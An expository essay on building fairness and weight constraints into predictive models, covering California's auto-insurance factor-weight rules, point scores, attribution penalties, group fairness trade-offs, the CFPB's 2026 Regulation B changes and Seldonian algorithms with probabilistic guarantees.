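State Farm, the state's largest car insurer, had an approved plan for liability cover on 2.75 million cars. In that plan, safety record weighed 20.65, mileage 13.64 and driving experience 10.51. Among the ten optional factors, territory (where the car was kept) weighed 34.60, gender and marital status together 25.10, years with the company 15.51, and having more than one car 14.52. The other six added up to 8.44.

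The plan complied because the regulations, which dated from 1996, compared the mandatory factors with the average weight of the optional ones. Everything depended on how to combine the ten:

| Way of combining the optional factors | Weight | Below driving experience (10.51)? |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the ten | 9.82 | Yes |
| Largest single factor, territory | 34.60 | No |
| Omit all ten at once | about 55.8 | No |
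| Sum of the ten | 98.17 | No |

Omitting all ten at once gives less than the sum because a discount and a surcharge on the same car cancel out.

An average is easy to lower by adding factors that hardly matter. State Farm's least important optional factor, the characteristics of a second driver, had a weight of 0.24, so it moved the average premium by 24 cents. Without it, the other nine would have averaged 10.88 and the plan would have broken the rule.

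Consumer groups and three cities, including Los Angeles, sued. They argued that voters had clearly ranked the optional factors below the mandatory ones, regardless of the actuaries' figures. Their expert, Birny Birnbaum, described the weights as public policy decisions and said reducing a factor's weight does not stop it from being related to risk. State Farm's actuary, Ina Becraft, conceded that the company sometimes departed from cost-based rates to spare many customers a sharp increase.

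The insurers and the Commissioner answered that the same law forbade arbitrary rates and required optional factors to reflect risk, and that its supporters had promised good drivers lower premiums. Becraft recalculated 200,000 policies so that each optional factor weighed less than every mandatory one. Premiums rose for 65 percent of good drivers. The average premium fell by 18 percent in Los Angeles County and rose by 85 percent in rural Inyo County.

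The state's 1994 study found much milder effects. Under a similar rule, 97 percent of the changes were either in the intended direction or within 10 percent of the current premium. The court thought both analyses had flaws. State Farm had merged two territorial factors into one, which made territory's weight and the necessary correction look larger. The state had altered some insurers' practices to make compliance easier. Hunstad's simulation, also from the state's insurance department, found that about 4 percent of customers would pay at least $100 more for six months of bodily injury cover and about 4 percent at least $100 less. Most would stay within $30 of their current premium.

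The court considered three readings of the law. If the combined weight of the optional factors had to stay below each mandatory factor, driving record and mileage would come first. But the evidence indicated that most good drivers would pay more, and that some premiums would rise or fall depending only on whether the insurer raised the weight of one set of factors or lowered the weight of the other. An earlier commissioner had adopted a combined limit, and a judge had blocked it in 1990. If the limit applied to each optional factor separately, it wouldn't keep territory's total weight low, because the regulations recognized two territorial factors, the frequency of claims in an area and their average cost. With mandatory weights of 10, 9 and 8, each territorial factor could weigh 7, making 14 together. The court upheld the third reading, which limited the average weight of the optional factors,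 as "a lawful choice among imperfect options".

The court's main reason was that the law rested on a false assumption. Voters heard that driving record would count for more than residence and that good drivers would pay less. Both could be true only if driving record predicted claims better than residence, but unrefuted evidence showed that residence was the strongest single predictor. The judges gave weight to the Commissioner's technical judgment about how to reconcile the two promises. The state's Supreme Court declined to review the case in March 2001, over the objections of three justices.

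The ruling is persuasive about the conflict but less so about the remedy. The court counted it in the regulations' favor that they created no need for pumping or tempering. But a weight limit has little effect if it never requires anyone to change a weight, and voters would hardly have needed one if the mandatory factors had been the best predictors.

The state later adopted a stricter rule. The California Code of Regulations' *Factor Weights*, as amended in 2006, requires each optional factor to weigh less than driving experience, and the text current in September 2024 still does. An insurer whose weights are out of order must multiply the distance between each relativity and the factor's average by a correction factor. State Farm's old plan would fail this rule. Lowering territory's weight from 34.60 to 10.51 would take a correction factor of about 0.30, which would cut a 50 percent surcharge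 for a bad neighborhood to about 15 percent. The company could instead raise the weights of the mandatory factors, since the regulation leaves that choice to the insurer.

Two gaps remain. The court's example of two territorial factors weighing 7 each would still comply if an insurer counts them separately. Insurers can also choose whether to calculate weights from their own insured vehicles or from a sample that the state publishes, such as the 10,000 records in the California Department of Insurance's *Information Related to Class Plan Development*. Because a weight depends on who is in the data, the same price list could satisfy the order on one set of records and violate it on the other.

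### Points with a ceiling

California corrects the weights after the insurer has estimated them. Modelers can also limit weights during training, most simply in a point score. Doctors use one called CHADS₂ to estimate the risk of stroke in patients with an irregular heartbeat. A patient gets one point each for recent heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke. The estimated risk rises from 1.9 percent at zero points to 18.2 percent at six.

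A panel of experts chose those points. Other medical scores came from rounding the coefficients of fitted models, which can reduce accuracy. Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, instead require the points to be whole numbers during training. The modeler sets a hard limit on each input's points, such as −10 to 10. The program then finds the points that minimize the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for every input used. The penalty sets how much accuracy an input must add to be kept, so at 0.01 an input stays only if it gets at least one more case in a hundred right. The modeler can set a higher penalty for a disfavored input, cap the number of inputs, or allow one input only when another is present. A rule that income may never carry more points than the payment record would be another inequality constraint.

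Limiting the points need not reduce accuracy. Ustun and Rudin prove that if the range is wide enough, some whole-number score makes no more mistakes on the training data than any given score with unrestricted coefficients. The range must be wider if some cases lie very close to the line between the two predictions. A narrow range leaves fewer scores that could fit the training data by luck. For ten inputs, a constant and 10,000 records, their simplest bound shows with 95 percent confidence that the error rate on new cases exceeds the training error rate by at most 4.3 percentage points if points run from −10 to 10, and 3.2 if they run from −2 to 2.

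Ustun and Rudin's later method, in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016), estimates a probability for each person instead of a yes or no. It also provides a certificate of optimality, a proof that no other score satisfying the same constraints has a lower value of the training objective. Without the certificate, a modeler who gets a poor score cannot tell whether the constraints are too tight or the search was bad. The certificate also lets managers compare the best score under a cap of 3 points with the best under a cap of 5 and see how much the tighter cap worsens the objective. The method works for small, simple models, but Ustun and Rudin had to design their own algorithm because standard solvers struggle even with those.

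A cap on points holds for every patient, since high blood pressure can never add more than one point to anyone's CHADS₂ score. But a cap does not determine which input matters most across all patients. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have high blood pressure and one in ten has had a stroke. Omitting blood pressure, by giving everyone the average of half a point, changes scores by 0.5 on average. Omitting stroke in the same way changes them by 0.36, because most patients have never had one. Stroke therefore has a smaller omission weight than blood pressure, even though it adds twice the points. A hospital that wanted stroke history to count most would have to decide whether that meant the most points or the largest omission weight. A transplant authority that wanted medical urgency to count for more than waiting time would face the same choice.

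### Limiting attributions

A neural network has no single coefficient for each input, so modelers who want to limit an input's influence usually work with attributions. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) describes the general method of adding to the loss a penalty on any function of any attribution measure. *Shapley Explanation Networks* (2021) describes a penalty that discourages any one input from becoming too important, for example in a security system where an attacker might tamper with a single sensor. Both methods discourage unwanted attributions during training but do not impose a hard constraint on them.

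In *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), Wang, Huang and colleagues compared this approach with deleting the inputs. They paired each of 100 people with the most similar person from another group, such as a man with a woman, and flagged the inputs whose attributions differed significantly between the two groups. In US census data on incomes, the method always flagged sex and family relationship, which includes the categories "husband" and "wife". Deleting the flagged inputs and retraining lowered accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points across nine datasets, while shrinking their influence with a penalty lowered it by 1.8 points. A small penalty weight left the inputs influential, and a very large one ruined the model's accuracy.

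Limiting the input's attribution therefore reduced accuracy more than deleting the input did, although a limit seems milder. According to Wang and colleagues, the limit's advantage is that it keeps the adjusted model closer to the original. For a lender that thinks an input should not count at all, deleting it is simpler and, on this evidence, more accurate. An attribution limit makes more sense for an input that should count, but less than it would in a model fitted without the limit.

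A follow-up by the same researchers, *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), adds the penalty from the start of training. The method matches each person with the most similar person in the other group and penalizes differences between their attributions, so it aims more at treating the pair equally than at capping any input's weight. Across seven datasets, average accuracy fell from 84.4 to 83.5 percent, and the average gap between the groups' rates of favorable predictions shrank from 0.191 to 0.122. But on COMPAS, a set of records about criminal defendants, the gap widened from 0.239 to 0.261, even though the attributions had become more alike.

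Their measure of success, the p-value from a statistical test on 100 matched pairs, also needs caution. The average rose from 0.158 to 0.917, and a value near 1 means the test found no sign of a difference. But a p-value measures the strength of the evidence for a difference, not its size, and a test with few pairs can miss a real difference. In the group's 2026 tests, models built to be unfair looked fairer when the comparison used fewer pairs.

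An input's attribution can fall while its influence persists through other inputs. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Dimanov and colleagues (2020) altered models until a sensitive input's attribution was close to zero, and found that the results for different groups were still unfair. The paper calls this correlation laundering, because proxies absorb the attribution of the protected attribute. *Where Not to Learn* (2026), whose method penalizes attributions that depart from human guidance, also cautions that agreement with the guidance does not establish what the model causally relies on.

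Whether an attribution measure detects a proxy depends on how it treats correlated inputs. *RKHS-SHAP* (2021) offers penalties on two versions of the Shapley value. The first measures how the score changes when the modeler sets an input and leaves the others unchanged. The second measures how the expected score changes when someone learns the input's value and what it reveals about the others. The paper recommends the second for fairness because it takes proxies into account.

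The two versions give different attributions for the imaginary insurer's prices after its input ban, $440 for street parking and $60 for a garage. Under the first version, group membership has an attribution of exactly zero because the formula never uses it. Under the second, learning that a driver belongs to the group raises the expected price by $114, from $250 to $364, because 80 percent of members park on the street. Learning it after the driver's parking is already known changes nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives membership an attribution of $57. The guarantee from a weight limit therefore depends on how weight is measured. If the insurer promised regulators that group membership would never weigh more than $10, the same prices would meet that limit under the first version and exceed it under the second.

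## Constraints on results across groups

A model can satisfy an input ban, a direction rule and a weight limit and still turn down one group of applicants far more often than another. A group constraint addresses that difference directly, but it does not determine how the model treats any particular person.

### Parity, equal opportunity and calibration

Suppose the lender compares two groups of 1,000 past applicants. Its score estimates each applicant's probability of repayment and is always either 0.90 or 0.40. The lender's earlier threshold of 0.66 reflects a gain of $400 per repaid loan, a loss of $600 per default, and the $60 it could earn by using the money for each loan elsewhere. It therefore approves everyone at 0.90 and refuses everyone at 0.40. Suppose also that it knows who would have repaid, though a real lender never learns this about the people it refuses.

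| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.90, approved | 800, of whom 720 would repay | 400, of whom 360 would repay |
| Score 0.40, refused | 200, of whom 80 would repay | 600, of whom 240 would repay |
| Would repay in all | 800 | 600 |

Statistical parity requires the same approval rate in every group, or the same average score if the score itself matters. The lender fails this requirement because it approves 80 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B. Equal opportunity requires the same approval rate among people who would repay. The lender fails this too, because it approves 720 of the 800 people in group A who would repay (90 percent) and 360 of the 600 in group B (60 percent). Calibration requires people with the same score to repay at the same rate in every group. The lender's scores are calibrated, since 90 percent of people who get 0.90 repay and 40 percent of people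 who get 0.40 repay in both groups.

US employment regulators use a looser version of parity, the four-fifths rule. They treat a selection rate below 80 percent of the most favored group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Group B's approval rate is half of group A's, which is below that threshold.

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) explains that modelers can impose a group constraint at several points. Before training, they can reweight the past records to weaken the link between group and outcome. During training, they can change the objective. An approval rate is hard to include in the objective because it counts people above a threshold, and a tiny change to the model usually doesn't change the count. Modelers therefore replace the count with a smooth approximation and apply a penalty or the Lagrangian method to it. They can also train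 a second model to predict each person's group from the first model's score, and penalize the first model when those predictions are correct.

After training, the modeler can leave the model unchanged and give each group its own threshold. To reach equal opportunity, the lender has to approve 540 of group B's 600 good borrowers, 180 more than now. The additional 180 must come from the 600 people who scored 0.40. The lender cannot tell which of those people will repay, so it must approve three-quarters of them at random. Of the 450 extra loans, 270 default. The 180 repaid loans earn $72,000 and the defaults lose $162,000, so the change costs $90,000, plus the $27,000 the same money would have earned elsewhere. The lender could also reach equal opportunity without adding loan losses by refusing a third of group A's best applicants at random, but that would help nobody in group B.

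Separate thresholds require the lender to know each applicant's group when it decides. In the US, Regulation B bans lenders from considering race, so they can't set separate thresholds by race. Methods applied during training need each person's group only in the past records.

### When a rule about individuals leaves a gap

A direction constraint might seem to make group constraints unnecessary. If a university's model favors the poorer of any two applicants with the same grades, poorer applicants ought to do well overall. Whether they do depends on how grades are distributed:

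| | Low grades | High grades | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer applicants | 0.3 (80% of them) | 0.8 (20% of them) | 0.40 |
| Richer applicants | 0.2 (20% of them) | 0.7 (80% of them) | 0.60 |

The poorer applicants score 0.1 higher at each grade level but 0.2 lower on average, because most of them have low grades. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. To equalize the averages, the university would have to raise the poorer applicants' bonus from 0.1 to 0.3 at each grade level.

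Wang and Gupta work with a one-sided version of statistical parity, which requires only that the poorer group's average be no lower than the richer group's. Their Lemma 1 limits how badly a model that obeys the direction constraint can miss that standard. Let f(x, rich) and f(x, poor) be the scores for applicants whose other inputs are x, with no score below zero. Let r(x) be the share of richer applicants with inputs x, and q(x) the share of poorer ones. Let C be the largest value of r(x)/q(x). Then the richer group's average is at most C times the poorer group's. The proof takes four lines:

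richer average = Σ f(x, rich) r(x)

≤ Σ f(x, poor) r(x)

= Σ f(x, poor) × [r(x)/q(x)] × q(x)

≤ C × Σ f(x, poor) q(x) = C × poorer average.

The second line uses the constraint that a poorer applicant never scores lower than a richer one with the same x. The last line replaces each ratio with the largest one.

In the university's case, the ratio is 0.2/0.8 at low grades and 0.8/0.2 at high grades, so C is 4. By the lemma, the richer group's average is at most 4 × 0.40 = 1.60, which is no help because no score exceeds 1. The bound becomes loose in the last line of the proof. The second line gives a bound of 0.70, fairly close to the true average of 0.60.

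A bound smaller than 4 would not hold for every model. A model that ignored poverty and gave 1 for high grades and 0 for low ones would satisfy the direction constraint, and its averages would be 0.8 and 0.2, a ratio of 4. The lemma is useful when the groups resemble each other. If the two groups had the same mix of grades, C would be 1 and the constraint would guarantee one-sided parity. Extra inputs usually raise C because they give the groups more ways to differ. With five independent inputs that each had a ratio of 4, C would be 4⁵, or 1,024.

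For yes-or-no decisions, Wang and Gupta offer another bound, which also uses the grades of the people accepted. If the scores in the table are acceptance rates, this bound is 1.71, against a true ratio of 1.5. It is much tighter than 4, but by Bayes' rule it equals the true ratio multiplied by the poorer applicants' smallest relative advantage (0.8/0.7). Anyone with the data to calculate it could usually compare the acceptance rates directly.

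### Does the constraint ever make the gap worse?

Lemma 2 shows that projection, the step already described for enforcing a direction constraint, cannot widen the gap in average score between the poorest group and the richest, because it never raises a score for the richest group or lowers one for the poorest. Suppose an unconstrained model gives low-grade applicants 0.2 if they are poorer and 0.4 if they are richer, and gives everyone with high grades 0.8. With the same mix of applicants, the poorer group averages 0.32 and the richer group 0.72. Projection moves both low-grade scores to 0.3, which changes the averages to 0.40 and 0.70 and reduces the gap from 0.40 to 0.30.

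Projection can still widen the gap between groups in the middle. Wang and Gupta construct an example with four poverty levels in which the gap between the two middle levels grows from 0.85 to 1.2. The quantity in the lemma, which they call an average violation, depends only on the two extreme groups because the other terms cancel. The lemma also applies only to a finished set of scores. A model trained under the constraint from the start may also change its weights on other inputs, and those changes could widen the gap.

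Meeting a constraint on group results does not guarantee fair treatment of individuals. Suppose men and women have the same distribution of heights, and a sports team accepts every man above the median height and every woman below it. The team accepts half of each sex, so statistical parity holds exactly, but tall women and short men have no chance. Similarly, a national agency may fund poorer schools more often on average but favor richer schools in some states. A direction constraint on school poverty would forbid this if state were the only other input.

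Wang and Gupta measured both kinds of result in their school-funding experiment. The gap in this table is the largest amount by which the model favored any richer poverty level over any poorer one, in percentage points:

| Inputs | Direction constraints | Parity gap | Equal-opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 28 | None | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 28 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.33 |

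The constraints narrowed every gap, but by less with 28 inputs, which Wang and Gupta attribute to weaker versions of their bounds. All the gaps were already under one percentage point, so the experiment doesn't show what a direction constraint does to a large disparity. The last equal-opportunity figure, a fall of 0.07 points, is also too small to trust. Only about 7,300 of the test projects were "exciting", or about 1,800 per poverty level if the levels were equal in size, and 0.07% of 1,800 is about one project.

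### Why group constraints conflict

A decision-maker who uses group constraints has to choose among them. The lender's score was calibrated but failed equal opportunity, and no other threshold would have fixed that without violating another constraint. Narla credits the general result to Chouldechova (2017), who studied tools that predict reoffending.

Treat each refusal as a prediction that the applicant would default. The base rate p is the share of a group who would default. Precision, v, is the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted. The true positive rate, t, is the share of defaulters whom the lender refuses, and the false positive rate is the share of good borrowers whom it refuses. Out of N applicants, the lender correctly refuses t × p × N. For each correct refusal there are (1 − v)/v mistaken ones. Dividing the mistakes by the number of good borrowers, (1 − p) × N,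 gives

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t.

In both groups, 60 percent of refused applicants would have defaulted, so v is 0.6. In group A, 20 percent of applicants would default (p = 0.2) and the lender refuses 60 percent of those (t = 0.6). The formula gives 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.6, so 10 percent of good borrowers are refused. In group B, p is 0.4 and t is 0.9, which gives 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.9, or 40 percent. A good borrower is therefore four times as likely to be refused in group B as in group A.

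If precision is the same in both groups, the formula makes the false positive rate equal to the true positive rate times a factor that depends on the base rate, which is 1/6 for group A and 4/9 for group B. Both error rates can then match across the groups only if the base rates match, the lender refuses no good borrowers, or it refuses no defaulters. Approving 450 more people in group B, as in the earlier calculation, cuts the group's false positive rate to 10 percent and leaves precision at 60 percent. But the lender then refuses only 22.5 percent of group B's defaulters, compared with 60 percent of group A's. If the lender had a better way to tell group B's defaulters from its good borrowers, it could still refuse 90 percent of the defaulters while refusing only 10 percent of the good borrowers. Precision in group B would then be 360 out of 420, or 86 percent, so a refusal would be much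 stronger evidence of default there than in group A.

Statistical parity also conflicts with equal error rates. If a lender refuses defaulters more often than good borrowers, at the same rates in each group, then the group with the higher default rate will have a higher refusal rate.

The conflict is a matter of arithmetic, but it depends on the recorded base rates, and they may be wrong or may have unfair causes. If the lender charged group B higher interest, some of its extra defaults could result from the price. Simply altering the records is no cure either. Sariola and colleagues (2026), whom Narla cites, resampled hiring data until the groups had equal base rates, and the usual measures then showed parity. Data from audit studies still showed a disparity of about 10 percent. (Audit studies typically send employers matched applications that differ only in a trait such as race.)

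### When group constraints help and when they harm

Narla's study, dated September 2026, applied one method to eight evaluations drawn from seven independent sources of data. The method sets separate thresholds for each group after training. Narla ran it on up to three types of model per evaluation, 21 combinations in all, and measured the parity gap, the difference between the highest and lowest rates of positive predictions. These are the results for boosted trees under a parity constraint, leaving out a second run on the bar-exam data:

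| Prediction | Groups compared | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Race | 85.7 | 57.1 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race | 35.1 | 3.0 |
| Income | Race | 30.2 | 37.3 |
| Student performance in math | Sex | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Use of medical care | Race | 9.2 | 1.3 |
| Default on consumer loans | Income band | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Default on farm loans | Type of business | 0.9 | 3.1 |

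Across all the models, the constraint narrowed 9 of the 14 gaps that began above 20 points and widened 3 of the 4 that began below 5. Narla suggests using the starting gap as a rough guide to whether the method will help.

The case for using it on large gaps is stronger than the five failures make it look. Four of them came from tiny groups. The reoffending test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and a single changed prediction in a group of seven moves its rate by 14 points. When Narla dropped groups with fewer than 30 test records, the gap in predicted income fell from 30.2 points to 7.8 instead of rising. The fifth failure came from a model that had nearly memorized its training records, so the thresholds Narla chose on those records worked poorly for new people. Choosing the thresholds on fresh records fixed the problem.

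The case against using the constraint on small gaps is weaker. It rests on three results, one of which is a rise in the gap from 1.8 points to 1.9. The other two come from the farm loans, where the groups are partnerships, corporations and other kinds of business. Before the constraint, the boosted trees predicted default for about 2 percent of those borrowers, and a model that flags so few borrowers can hardly have a large gap. Afterwards they flagged 16 to 19 percent. The gap tripled, but the ratio of the partnerships' rate to the corporations' moved from 0.65 to 1.04, much closer to equal. Whether the constraint did harm therefore depends on whether the lender measures differences or ratios.

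A decision-maker should look at the rates themselves as well as the ratio between them. On the consumer loans, the boosted trees first predicted default 2.8 times as often for the lowest income quarter as for the highest. After the constraint the two rates were almost equal, because the model now predicted default for about 40 percent of borrowers in every income quarter, up from under 4 percent, although only 20 percent actually defaulted. A lender that refused everyone flagged would have refused far more poor borrowers than before.

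The constraint may not have caused all of this. The original models used a standard threshold, while the constrained ones used thresholds that weigh errors on defaulters and on good borrowers equally, and Narla did not test the threshold change by itself. The same problem affects the accuracy figures. On one version of the bar-exam data, the method cut the gap by 96 to 97 percent for all three models, but accuracy fell by 1 point for one model and by about 15 points for the other two.

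A result on one set of records may not carry over to another. According to Narla, Friedler and colleagues (2019) found that methods of this kind were sensitive to how the researchers split the data into training and test sets.

### The end of the effects test in US lending

For nearly fifty years, American lending rules included a condition on results, known as the effects test. It came from Supreme Court cases on employment and entered Regulation B in 1977. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* reprints the old wording. A practice that had a disproportionately negative impact on a protected group could be prohibited unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably achieve as well by less disparate means.

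The test never required statistical parity. If groups A and B were races, approval rates of 80 and 40 percent would have called for an explanation, and the lender could have answered that its score predicts repayment equally well in both groups. The next issue would have been whether another model could predict repayment as well with a smaller gap. Because many models are often about equally accurate, the test gave lenders a reason to look for such a model.

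The CFPB's amendments removed that reason in July 2026, at least under this regulation. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.6*, a practice that is neutral on its face now breaks the rule only if it is a deliberate proxy for a protected trait. A ban on using race may push extra weight onto a borrower's neighborhood, as the imaginary insurer's ban did with street parking, but under the new wording this is not a violation if nobody intended it. The rules on treatment remain, including the ban on considering race and the rule on points for old age.

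The amendments also removed one way for lenders to pursue better results for a group. Regulation B lets lenders run special credit programs for disadvantaged people, but for-profit lenders may no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains.

The CFPB argues mainly from the text of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" listed traits. The bureau concludes that this phrase does not refer to the effects of an action, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026). It contrasts the law with the Fair Housing Act, which it accepts as covering effects. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that Russell Vought, the bureau's acting director, presented the change as part of the administration's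 campaign against race-based policies. The change can also be defended in principle, because a lender that answers for its approval rates by race has to find out or estimate each applicant's race, and may adjust its model as a result.

NCLC replies that regulators and courts read the law to include an effects test for fifty years, that Congress amended the law several times without objecting, and that the congressional reports on it endorsed the test. This history seems to be the critics' best argument. They also rely on a 2015 Supreme Court ruling on housing, but that ruling applies to laws whose text "refers to the consequences of actions", and this law's phrase "on the basis of" more naturally describes a motive.

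Bloomberg Government reports that claims will now need proof of intentional bias, such as emails. It also reports that consumer advocates and Democratic lawmakers think such proof will be much harder to find as lenders rely on AI. Their concern is reasonable, because the extra weight on a proxy comes from a correlation in the data, so emails would not show it.

The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*). On May 27, 2026, two fair housing and lending nonprofits and two consultancies sued in the District of Columbia. They argue that the rule is arbitrary, contrary to law and beyond the bureau's authority, and that the acting director's appointment was invalid (Orrick, *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule*, 2026). On October 29, the National Urban League and an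 association of Massachusetts community developers sued in federal court in Massachusetts (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). News outlets had reported no ruling in either case by early December.

Other federal agencies have made similar changes. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). Borrowers can still bring these claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages and other loans secured on a home. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, they may have to rely on state law. NCLC notes that New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a disparate impact may be illegal there, and that Maryland added protections against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law in May 2026.

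## Constraints that hold with a stated probability

A monotonicity constraint holds for every possible applicant, but a rule about results, such as equal approval rates for older and younger people, also depends on who applies. The lender can check such a rule only on a sample of past borrowers, so it can guarantee the rule for next year's applicants only with some probability.

### How many cases a guarantee takes

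Suppose the managers decide that the model may refuse at most 5 percent of the applicants aged 62 or over who would repay. The lender keeps some records of older borrowers who did repay out of training, and finds that the model would have refused 2 percent of them. The true rate among all such applicants may be higher, because the sample may have been lucky. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how much luck could have helped. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true rate is no higher than

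observed rate + √(ln(1/δ) / (2m)),

where m is the number of held-out cases and δ is the chance of error that the lender accepts. For 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is 2.996. The observed rate is 0.02 and the limit is 0.05, so the margin can be at most 0.03. That requires m to be at least 2.996 / (2 × 0.03²), or 1,665 cases. Other observed rates give very different numbers:

| Observed refusal rate | Cases needed for 95% confidence | Cases needed for 99% confidence |
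|---|---|---|
| 0% | 600 | 922 |
| 2% | 1,665 | 2,559 |
| 4% | 14,979 | 23,026 |

Raising the confidence level takes fairly little extra data, but certifying a model that sits close to the limit takes a great deal. This is a problem because training tends to push a model up to the limit.

Hoeffding's inequality requires so many cases because it holds for any distribution of outcomes between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no outcome, an exact calculation shows that 200 cases with four refusals would be enough, since a model with a true rate of 5 percent would refuse four or fewer only 2.6 percent of the time. Many researchers instead use Student's t-test, which assumes that sample averages follow a bell curve. If the model refuses two out of 100 cases, the t-test gives an upper limit of 4.3 percent on its refusal rate, and the model passes. But a model with a true rate just over 5 percent would refuse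 two or fewer about 12 percent of the time, so the real chance of error is more than twice the stated one.

### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues built this kind of check into training in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) and expanded the work in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (*Science*, 2019). They named their algorithms Seldonian after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

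The user supplies a measure of undesirable behavior, g, which is positive when the behavior is unacceptable, and a tolerated failure probability, δ. In the lender's case, g is the refusal rate among older good payers minus 0.05. If D is the training data and a(D) is the model that the algorithm returns, a Seldonian algorithm must satisfy

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

The program first splits the data into two parts, 20 percent and 80 percent in the version that predicts numbers. It uses the smaller part to look for the most accurate model that seems likely to pass a later test on the larger part. The search uses a wider margin than the test, twice as wide in one version, because a model that barely passes on one sample will often fail on another. The test calculates an upper limit for g. If the limit is zero or less, the program returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

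The split matters because a search through many models can turn up one that looks acceptable only by luck. Suppose 100 models all break the rule slightly, and each has a 5 percent chance of looking acceptable on a given sample. If those chances were independent, at least one model would look acceptable more than 99 percent of the time. For the same reason, a lender that gets "No Solution Found" should not adjust the model and repeat the test on the same held-out records. Using fresh records for each attempt helps, but if 14 bad candidates in a row each have a 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is still slightly above 50 percent.

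Thomas and colleagues explain that the 95 percent probability describes the procedure over many possible data sets, since a finished model either breaks the rule or doesn't. Among the models that pass the test, more than 5 percent can break the rule. Suppose 100 lenders run the procedure, and the candidate model breaks the rule at 80 of them. The test might pass four of those 80 and 16 of the 20 good candidates. Only four of the 100 lenders end up with a bad model, so the guarantee holds, but one in five of the models in use breaks the rule.

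An algorithm that always returned "No Solution Found" would satisfy the definition, so a good algorithm must also find a compliant model when one exists. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022), which applies the approach to the later effects of a model's decisions, proves that its method does so with a probability that approaches one as the data grow. Returning no model is useful only if there is another way to decide. The lender could have its staff decide, but Thomas and colleagues accept that the framework may not suit applications that require a decision and have no such fallback.

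### Grades and insulin

Thomas and colleagues tested the method on records of 43,303 students in Brazil. They predicted each student's grade average over the first three semesters, on a scale from 0 to 4, from nine entrance exam scores. They defined unfairness as a difference between women and men in average prediction error, and tolerated a difference of up to 0.05 points with a δ of 0.05. In the results below, a negative number means predictions were too low for women relative to men.

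| Method | Difference in average error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | −0.28 |
| Neural network | −0.27 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | −0.27 |
| Linear regression with a small penalty | −0.26 |
| Linear regression with a penalty ten times larger | −0.04 |
| Seldonian regression | 0.03 |
| Seldonian regression with the small penalty | 0.03 |
| Seldonian regression with the larger penalty | 0.01 |

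The larger penalty worked without the safety test, but a modeler who had guessed the smaller one would have removed almost none of the gap. With the test, either penalty was acceptable. The Seldonian models had slightly larger errors overall.

These figures come from the t-test version, and the strict version could not have produced them. A prediction error can lie anywhere from −4 to 4, so the difference between a woman's error and a man's has a range of 16 points. The test had at most about 17,300 such pairs, so the margin from Hoeffding's inequality is at least 0.165, more than three times the tolerance. Certifying even a model with no measured gap would have taken about 189,000 pairs.

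The experiment also gives little evidence of how often the method fails. Thomas and colleagues trained each method 43,303 times, leaving out a different student each time, and the Seldonian versions returned a model every time. But any two training sets share all but one student, so the 43,303 runs are much closer to a single trial than to independent ones.

A second experiment, on predicting whether a student's grade average would reach 3.0, is better evidence. It used 250 training sets at each of several sizes. For each of five definitions of fairness, including parity and equal opportunity, the Seldonian algorithms broke the rule in fewer than 5 percent of trials. Two existing fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each failed on at least one definition. The comparison is a little unfair because neither was designed for all five, but both also failed on definitions they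 were designed for when data were scarce. With small samples the Seldonian algorithms often returned no model, and they sometimes lost accuracy. The rules were also loose, allowing a gap of 15 percentage points for parity and 20 for equal opportunity.

The insulin experiment used a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, who must inject insulin before each meal. Too much causes low blood sugar, which can be fatal, and too little leaves blood sugar high. The dose formula has two settings that vary from person to person. A doctor would choose a range for each, and the program would use records of past days to pick one of 27 narrower ranges. The rule was that the change must not make low blood sugar more common. Because there were so few candidates, the program tested them all on the same data and divided the 5 percent chance of error among 28 bounds, one for each candidate and one for the doctor's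 original ranges.

Without the safety test, the program always recommended a change, and the change often made low blood sugar more common, even though the objective penalized it. With the test, the program never recommended such a change in any of the 200 trials at each amount of data. It sometimes recommended a change after one month of records and always did after five. The test seems to have caused little delay. The program without it needed about 75 days of data before its changes were safe 95 percent of the time, and the program with it began recommending changes frequently at about the same point.

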